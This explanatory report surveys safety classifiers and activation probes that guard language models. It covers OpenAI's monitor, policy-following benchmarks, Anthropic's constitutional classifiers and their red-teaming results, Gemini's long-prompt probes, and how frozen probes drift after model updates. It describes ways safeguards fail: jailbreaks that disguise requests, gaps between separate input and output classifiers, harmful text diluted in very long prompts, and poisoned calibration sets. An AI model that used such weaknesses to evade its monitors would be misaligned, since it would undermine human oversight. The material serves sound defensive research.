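Earlier versions of the text classifiers and the reasoning monitor guarded other models, whereas OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model. In offline tests, the monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. The test examples included borderline cases from production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in production. The 2025 test set had a different mix of examples, so the 83.8% recall for ChatGPT agent is not a suitable baseline for Astra.

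The monitor can also support different rules for different users. OpenAI blocks some dual-use help for ordinary users of Astra, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, but allows more of it for vetted research organisations. It still monitors these organisations' conversations and forbids the most dangerous kinds of help. A monitor that returns a category suits this arrangement because the same category can lead to a block for one user and an answer for another.

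SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The test measures the model and its safeguards together, and OpenAI had also improved Astra's own refusals, so the monitor's share of the gain is unknown. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts in this test, so Astra may still have room to improve.

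### Policies outside the training data

OpenAI wrote the policies that its monitor applies and trained the monitor to follow them. Other companies have different rules. The gaming platform Roblox restricts requests for donations and attempts to lead users to other platforms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobloxGuard-Eval, a test of 2,872 prompts and responses labelled under Roblox's policy. The table compares F1 scores on this test with scores on BeaverTails, a public dataset of more familiar harms.

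| Classifier | RobloxGuard-Eval | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% | 69.7% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% | 84.4% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% | 77.6% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% | 86.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 83.8% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% | 87.3% |

Four established classifiers score below 30% on Roblox's rules. Llama Guard 3's score implies that it caught only about 2% of the violations, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. Roblox's own classifier starts from a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, so a small base model does not explain Llama Guard 3's low score.

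The training data explain most of the gap. Nandwana and colleagues gave Roblox's policy document to a language model and had it invent prompts that might lead to violations. Other models wrote responses and labelled them, which produced about 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples. Without these synthetic examples, the classifier's score fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Its high score is therefore evidence that developers can generate good training data from a policy, but weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a policy it wasn't trained on. Removing written reasoning from the training data raised the score on this test from 79.6% to 82.3%.

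GPT-4o's 66.3% is better evidence of reading the policy, because Nandwana and colleagues did not train it on Roblox's rules. But the benchmark barely tests some of the most unusual rules, with only five examples of soliciting donations and two of paid random items.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether classifiers follow the policy, by keeping the item the same and changing the rules. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 questions about 265 images. All but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A policy for medical education, for example, might allow nudity that a family-safe policy forbids. Each question combines seven rules, one for each kind of risk, and the classifier should block the image if it breaks any of them. Besides F1, the researchers report a Policy Shift Score, which gives a model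 credit only when its verdict changes correctly with the policy. A classifier that blocks every picture of a weapon therefore gets no credit for blocking them when the policy forbids weapons.

Llama Guard 4 had an average Policy Shift Score of 1.6 out of 100, so it almost never adjusted its verdicts correctly when the policy changed. The large general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did better, scoring 45.5 and 50.6. Reasoning raised the score of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. The researchers trained their own 7-billion-parameter classifier on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and it scored 72.1 in under 0.2 seconds.

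That training carried over only partly to new policies. The classifier's accuracy was 86.3% on policies of the kind used in training and 69.9% on held-out ones. Gemini, without this training, reached 78.3% on the held-out policies, and human reviewers reached 90%. Song and colleagues tested only images, Nandwana and colleagues tested only text, and neither group tested gpt-oss-safeguard. On other organisations' policies, gpt-oss-safeguard could perform better or worse than these results suggest.

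### What a new policy can and cannot change

When a new guarded model needs stricter rules, a different line between acceptable and dangerous help, or separate rules for vetted users, a developer can often change only the policy. The classifier may also handle a new category of harm without further training if the policy describes it clearly and the classifier already knows enough about the subject. The Roblox results are a reason to test this before relying on it.

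As with Llama Guard, a new type of input still requires training, so no policy will enable gpt-oss-safeguard to check images. In OpenAI's two-stage design, a new subject such as cybersecurity also requires a topic classifier that recognises it, because the monitor can't apply its rules to text it never receives. A more precise description of the forbidden content may not stop a jailbreak that disguises a request so well that the monitor can't identify its subject.

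Even when only the policy changes, developers need labelled examples to check the new wording. OpenAI suggests running a revised policy on content before enforcing it, to find definitions that are too broad. In the houseplant forum, a ban on all requests for money would catch the disguised sales, but also a member collecting for a new greenhouse.

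## Constitutional classifiers and the models they have guarded

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn their rules during training, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy each time it runs. Developers use the written rules to generate training examples, so changing a rule means generating new examples and training again. But a language model writes and labels the examples, so people don't have to label thousands of texts by hand, as they did for the first Llama Guard.

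### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they wrote for chemical weapons. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading export controls or suppliers' checks. The much longer harmless part lists ordinary chemistry, such as household products and school experiments, and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier's only task is to catch chemical weapons content. The researchers trained it to let requests about these other crimes through and left the guarded model to refuse them.

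Training on examples from the rules for harmless content improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, because it let developers set a lower threshold for blocking. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, its developers have to set a high threshold to avoid blocking students' questions, and more attacks then score below it.

The researchers generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to answer requests but not to refuse harmful ones. This model wrote queries on each topic in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless responses to them. Another language model removed any examples in which the helpful-only model had refused anyway.

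Next, the researchers varied the examples. They translated and paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions before them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. The classifier then saw the same request in many forms, and the label still applied because the meaning had not changed. More training data and more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust. For an early prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They dropped these examples from a later version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisier. Finally, they added ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors instead of users' conversations.

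The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on all this data. For the input classifier, they put the user's prompt inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence, which the classifier completes to say whether the dialogue was harmful. The output classifier has an extra layer that gives a probability of harm after every token. Its training minimises this loss:

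L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here T is the length of the response in tokens, y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful response and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. L_next is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, which helps the network keep its general language ability. λ sets the weight of L_next.

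Since one score above the threshold is enough to stop a response, the researchers replaced p_t during training with (1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p_1, …, p_t), a mix of the current estimate and the highest so far. They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

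The classifiers worked best when they started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been through pretraining. Versions already trained as assistants did worse, probably because that training had already shaped what they treated as harmful. For example, an assistant model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the constitution forbids only chemical weapons.

The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the input and output classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. On single WildChat prompts, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.

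### What the first classifiers achieved

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published tests of two systems. The first was a prototype, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted attack got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

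The second system was practical to deploy. The researchers fine-tuned it from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the chemical weapons constitution, to guard an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

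Most of the extra cost came from processing prompts. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the input classifier handled about 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers processed. The percentage overhead also depends on the guarded model. A classifier with a fixed cost adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so a lower overhead on a new model doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become more efficient.

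The false positives were concentrated in chemistry. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers blamed these mistakes on the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier let through a harmful amount of text before stopping the response.

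Human red-teamers attacked the prototype, but the researchers tested the second system only with automated attacks. A later public challenge provided some evidence from human attackers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 participants got past the chemical weapons classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more.

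### Reusing the recipe

Anthropic's researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model for the prototype, Haiku 3.5 for its successors and Haiku 4.5 for the systems after those. Each change of base model required new training, because the weights of one fine-tuned network can't be copied into a different network. The constitution, the method of generating examples and the procedure for setting thresholds work with any base model. Researchers can also use the same labelled examples to train a probe.

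Much of the recipe also doesn't depend on the guarded model. The constitution describes topics, and the training responses come from a helpful-only model, so the data don't become obsolete just because developers deploy a new assistant. If users send the new assistant a kind of request that the constitution doesn't cover, the developers can add a category and generate examples for it. They can also reduce false positives this way. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues did so by adding wrongly flagged harmless topics to the constitution and retraining the classifier.

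A newer base model can give developers a reason to train a new classifier even when the old one still works. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the new classifier alone cut the computation required to about a third, partly through more efficient software. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) had already listed more capable base models among the planned improvements to its classifiers.

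A new classifier built with an existing method still needs its own tests. Anthropic warned in its safeguards report that the results of the public challenge might not hold for the classifiers it was about to deploy, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Either change could let more attacks through. Real attackers might also need answers to easier questions than the ones in the challenge.

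Anthropic has also tested classifiers on one model to prepare for guarding another. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against new classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it continued the programme with the classifiers deployed on that model. It had also tested updated classifiers before the launch, so the ones on Opus 4 may have had different weights from those tested on Sonnet 3.7.

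### Three systems, two guarded models

In the best published comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used human red-teaming to test three systems of text classifiers. All three used a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first system had separate input and output classifiers and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Red-teamers found attacks that worked because neither classifier processed the whole exchange. The researchers therefore built a second system, which guarded Claude Opus 4 and used a single exchange classifier. This classifier checks the prompt alone, then checks the response in the context of the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time as the model writes. The ordinary input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without special training. The second system cost 50% more to run than the first because it used a Haiku-sized model to check responses,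 while the first had used a smaller one.

The third system, a cascade, also guarded Opus 4. A small exchange classifier, about a third the size of the main one, reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange it reads, it adds an average of 0.1 units across all exchanges, while the small one adds about 0.33. The small classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total cost, so making it cheaper would save the most money.

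| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Base model of the classifier | Haiku 3.5 for input, a smaller internal model for output | Haiku 3.5 | A small internal model, then Haiku 4.5 |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 |
| Refusal rate in production | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% |
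| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 |

The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each scoring at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. They divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some systems faced far more attacks than others. They included only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifiers, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

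On these figures, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers and about half the refusal rate. A stricter threshold alone would normally have increased refusals, so the improvement in both suggests that the exchange classifier was better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones. However, the refusal rates come from each system's first week in production, so the classifiers may have seen different users and requests.

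The most serious attacks are harder to compare. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. The researchers report only that no single attack on the cascade got the full detail on every question, which is harder to achieve. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A later system, which used a probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of all, at one in about 198,000 queries.

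### The footnote about the guarded model

The comparison between the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier also changes the guarded model, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but don't think it affects the comparison substantially, because they read Sharma and colleagues as showing that the classifier's robustness mainly determines the whole system's robustness. If that holds generally, a developer could test a classifier on one model and largely trust the result for that model's successor.

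The footnote doesn't cite a particular experiment. Its most likely source is a test in which Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming programme and added one defence at a time. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least half as well as one from a helpful-only model.

| Defences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% |
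| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The first two rows compare two versions of the guarded model, one trained to refuse and one not. Refusal training reduced the success rate by only 2 points, and the input classifier then reduced it by another 12, so the classifiers mattered more than the model's own refusals for these attacks. The argument in the footnote would therefore be reasonable if Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 differed only in how readily they refuse.

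But every row in the table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment shows how much the classifiers helped one model, not what happens when the same classifiers guard a different one. Models also differ in how well they answer, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past the defences and the model then gives a useful answer:

P(success) = P(passes the classifier) × P(useful answer, given that it passes)

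The guarded model affects the second probability. If a new model is twice as likely to give a useful answer to the prompts that get through, twice as many attacks succeed, even though the classifier is as good as before. The difference defended in the footnote is also only about a factor of two. Much can depend on what happens after a prompt gets through. In the first row, 16% of attacks succeeded with no defences, so 84% failed to produce a sufficiently detailed answer. The researchers think this was mainly because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

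The guarded model may also affect the first probability, since output and exchange classifiers process what it writes. Sharma and colleagues suspected that their output classifier did especially well on some new jailbreaks because those jailbreaks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. If so, a model that still writes clearly under the same jailbreak could be harder to guard with the same classifier.

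The change of model could have biased the comparison in either direction. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of its tests related to these weapons. If Opus 4 also gave better answers to disguised requests, the exchange classifier had the harder job, and its real advantage was larger than measured. If Opus 4 refused more of the attacks that got past the classifier, the real advantage was smaller.

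### Small counts and changing tests

Chance could also explain much of the difference. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, and red-teamers found two in the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the cascade is somewhat better. At the same rate, 569,000 queries would have produced about eleven vulnerabilities instead of five, and a result that favourable would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Both calculations assume that the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one person found several related attacks.

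The exchange classifier and the cascade both guarded Opus 4, so comparing them avoids the problem in the footnote. Their vulnerability rates are almost identical, but the rates are based on only two and five vulnerabilities, so one system could easily be twice as vulnerable as the other. Cunningham and colleagues also made several other changes between the two rounds, including switching the main classifier's base model from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and replacing four of the eight test questions.

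Replacing questions can greatly change the result. In the red-teaming of the prototype, only four reports answered the hardest question with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model, while more than 30 did so for the easiest. The cascade would therefore look more robust than it was if the four new questions were harder than the ones they replaced, and less robust if they were easier.

The researchers also raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions with their scoring guides, which improved the quality of submissions. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the cascade may have been stronger than its rate suggests. However, the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. This gave red-teamers less reason to report an attack that answered six of the eight, even though it still counted as a serious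 vulnerability.

A direct test of the footnote would keep the classifier, its threshold and the questions the same and change only the guarded model. Testing both designs in the footnote this way would require four combinations: separate classifiers and an exchange classifier, each on Sonnet 3.7 and on Opus 4. The published comparison includes only the separate classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier on Opus 4. Rerunning the recorded attacks on the two missing combinations would be an easy first step, but red-teamers tailored those attacks to particular systems. People would also need to develop new attacks against each combination, with enough queries to find more than a handful of vulnerabilities.

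## Probes that read the guarded model's activations

Some of a language model's activations vary with how harmful the conversation is, and a probe uses them to estimate the probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model computes its activations anyway, whereas a text classifier has to run the whole conversation through a second network.

Probes take little compute, but unlike text classifiers, they depend on the guarded model's activations. Developers fit a probe to the activations of one version of the model, so it may misjudge those of the next version.

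### How a probe scores a token

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind. After each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token, W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95.

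Each of a language model's many layers has its own activations. The researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one long list, and about 1.4% of the attacks in their tests succeeded against a probe that read this list. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

To estimate how much computation a probe needs, they used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as an example and assumed it had 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it performs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token for a model with 4 billion parameters. That is about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe performs.

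The formula also shows why a probe is specific to one set of weights. Each number in W applies to one position in the list of activations, and what that position represents depends on how the guarded model was trained. The same position will represent different things in two models trained separately. If the models also differ in width, their lists have different lengths and the formula can't be applied at all.

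The problem is less obvious with a fine-tuned successor, which has the same number of activations as its predecessor and uses them similarly. The old probe therefore runs without an error and returns plausible scores, but only a test can show whether those scores still mean the same thing.

### Training with one label per exchange

Each exchange in the training data has one label, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed ordinary training in two ways.

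The probe's logits were averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. If one token gets a logit of 8 and the other fifteen get −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of harm of only 0.2. The odd token on its own would give a probability above 0.999. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window, so the system updates one stored number after each token instead of keeping the last 16 scores.

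The second change was to the loss, which gives more weight to the tokens that the probe considers most harmful:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

z̄_t is the averaged logit at token t, y is the label of the exchange, and BCE is the same penalty for wrong probabilities that Sharma and colleagues used. The sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s, so the weights add up to 1. A smaller τ concentrates more of the weight on the highest logits instead of spreading it evenly. The researchers set τ to 1.

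The weighting helps, for example, when two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment but only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Under an ordinary loss, the conflicting labels push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared paragraph. Under the weighted loss, a token in that paragraph with a logit of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a later, dangerous token with a logit of 3, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss.

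In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a system where a single flag can stop the response. The probe performed best with both changes and worst with neither.

The researchers needed only about a quarter of their labelled exchanges, because more examples didn't improve the probe. They took the labels from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but the original labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Neither set of labels depends on the probe, so a developer can run the same exchanges through a new guarded model, collect its activations and fit a new probe.

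### The system on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cunningham and colleagues first tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With thresholds set for the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe stopped more attacks than the smallest text classifier from their cascade and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers, whose scores were more similar to each other than to the probe's. The probe draws on the guarded model's processing of the text, which may be why it makes different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which probably inflates the results a little, although equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku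 classifier.

The production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a cascade. A probe monitors every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

During the shadow deployment in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The combined score therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated, so the probe can raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable if it blocked exchanges itself.

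The reduction in compute follows from these rates. If the Haiku classifier again uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it reads, the earlier cascade used about 0.43 units per exchange. With a probe that uses nearly no compute in place of the small text classifier, and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055 units, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

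The evidence for better robustness is weaker. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the two systems may well be equally robust. The guarded model had also changed, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

In this design, the probe selects the exchanges that the text classifier reads and then contributes to the final score. If Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 and kept the old probe, a fall in the probe's scores could keep harmful exchanges from reaching the text classifier, even if that classifier still worked well on the exchanges it received.

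### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that read only the user's prompts. The researchers trained most of these probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts lengthened with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

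| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

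The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the harmless text still outweighs the request. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens finds the request, but then any of the 900,000 tokens can cause a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Like Anthropic's smoothing, this requires several neighbouring tokens to look harmful.

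Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The difference matters more for probes than for text classifiers, because a developer may have to retrain the probe for every new model.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. They weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false-positive rate on legitimate security questions. Each threshold depends on the scale of its probe's scores, so it suits another model only if that model's activations produce similar scores.

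Google's researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini products.

### A new model under an old probe

Anthropic and Google trained these probes for the models they guarded. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) instead kept the old probe and changed the model. They used pairs of open models where the second was an update of the first, such as a base model and the assistant made from it.

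For each pair, they averaged the earlier model's activations over the tokens of a prompt and trained linear probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They picked the layer that worked best and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same test prompts through the later model without changing the probe or the threshold, so any difference in the results came from the update and not from a change in what users asked.

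They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. The table shows how often the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

| Updates | Cases | At least doubled | Halved or lower | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to assistant, or to a newer base model | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Newer assistant releases and individual training steps | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

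The false-positive rate rose most when the assistant version of Mistral 7B v0.1 replaced the base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The true-positive rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a developer who tested only harmful prompts would think the update had greatly improved the probe.

The opposite happened when version 0.2 of the Mistral assistant replaced version 0.1. The true-positive rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. This failure is harder to notice in use, because users complain when a classifier blocks harmless requests, but few people will report that it has stopped blocking harmful ones.

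AUROC barely changed with either update, falling from 0.917 to 0.911 for the first and from 0.978 to 0.973 for the second. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. A developer who checked only AUROC would have kept all of these probes.

The size of the version change did not reliably predict how much the false-positive rate rose. Moving from the base model Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B roughly tripled the rate, while moving from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised it by only 17%. The four later training steps of two assistants, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, left the rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

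The first group had more failures, but this doesn't show that base models are the main problem, because either of two differences in method could have contributed. Shire and Kim gave every model in the first group the prompt as plain text, while in the second they gave assistants their usual chat formatting. They also chose the first group's models without a rule fixed in advance. The second group better matches what happens when a company replaces one assistant with another, and there the rate at least doubled or halved in three of nine cases.

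### Stable ranking, shifted scores

An invented example shows how the error rates can change so much while AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way and the threshold stays at 2.33.

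| Effect of the update on every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Adds 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Multiplies by 1.2, then adds 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

Adding 0.5 to every score keeps the prompts in the same order, so AUROC can't change. But a harmless prompt that scored 2 before the update now scores 2.5 and gets flagged. The threshold is far out in the distribution's tail, so a small shift greatly changes the share of prompts beyond it. Widening the distribution has a similar effect, because it pushes the highest scores further out.

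To see whether real updates work like this, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores of the harmless prompts to match the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, then calculated the false-positive rate from the adjusted scores. They did this at seven layers for each of nine updates in the second group. The calculated change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cases.

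Many of those rates had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. The calculation matched 17 of the 22 that had changed substantially. Adjusting only the mean matched 9 of them, so the change in spread matters too. These calculations use the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate they reproduce, so they can explain a change afterwards but can't predict it.

The size of the shift may depend on what the fine-tuning data contains. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on two safety datasets. Both safety datasets moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than the general instructions did. For one of them, the rate at the worst layer reached 21 times its target after only 25 training steps, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the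 probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that an update meant to make a model safer can disrupt the probe that guards it.

### Checking and re-setting the threshold

A developer can detect most of these shifts without labelling anything new. The check needs the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold. The developer runs them through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the probe's new scores, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

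estimated ratio = Q((T − μ_new) / s_new) / Q((T − μ_old) / s_old)

T is the threshold, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and Q(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution above x. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the third row of the example above, the ratio is 6.4% / 1% = 6.4, so the check would raise an alarm.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 case-layer combinations from the first group of updates. It flagged 91.8% of those in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the combinations with such changes.

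Counting how many stored prompts now score above the threshold worked about as well as the formula, catching 93.6% and clearing 88.6%. Neither method measures the true-positive rate, which requires a set of harmful prompts that people have already labelled.

If the rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold from the same stored prompts. In the example with the shift of 0.5 and the spread of 1.2, the new threshold would be 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33, or about 3.29. That brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and the true-positive rate back to 75%.

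A new threshold restores the performance of real probes less completely. With thresholds reset using 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group. But for the Mistral update with the largest rise, the true-positive rate fell from 0.791 to 0.351, below the 0.396 measured before the update. Most of the apparent improvement in detection had come from flagging more prompts of every kind. In the cases without this update, the true-positive rate stayed close to its old value or above it.

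The stored prompts must all be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. Ten clearly harmful prompts in the set can therefore take the top ten places and raise the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim contaminated the set with the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Developers therefore need to check the set carefully and control who can change it.

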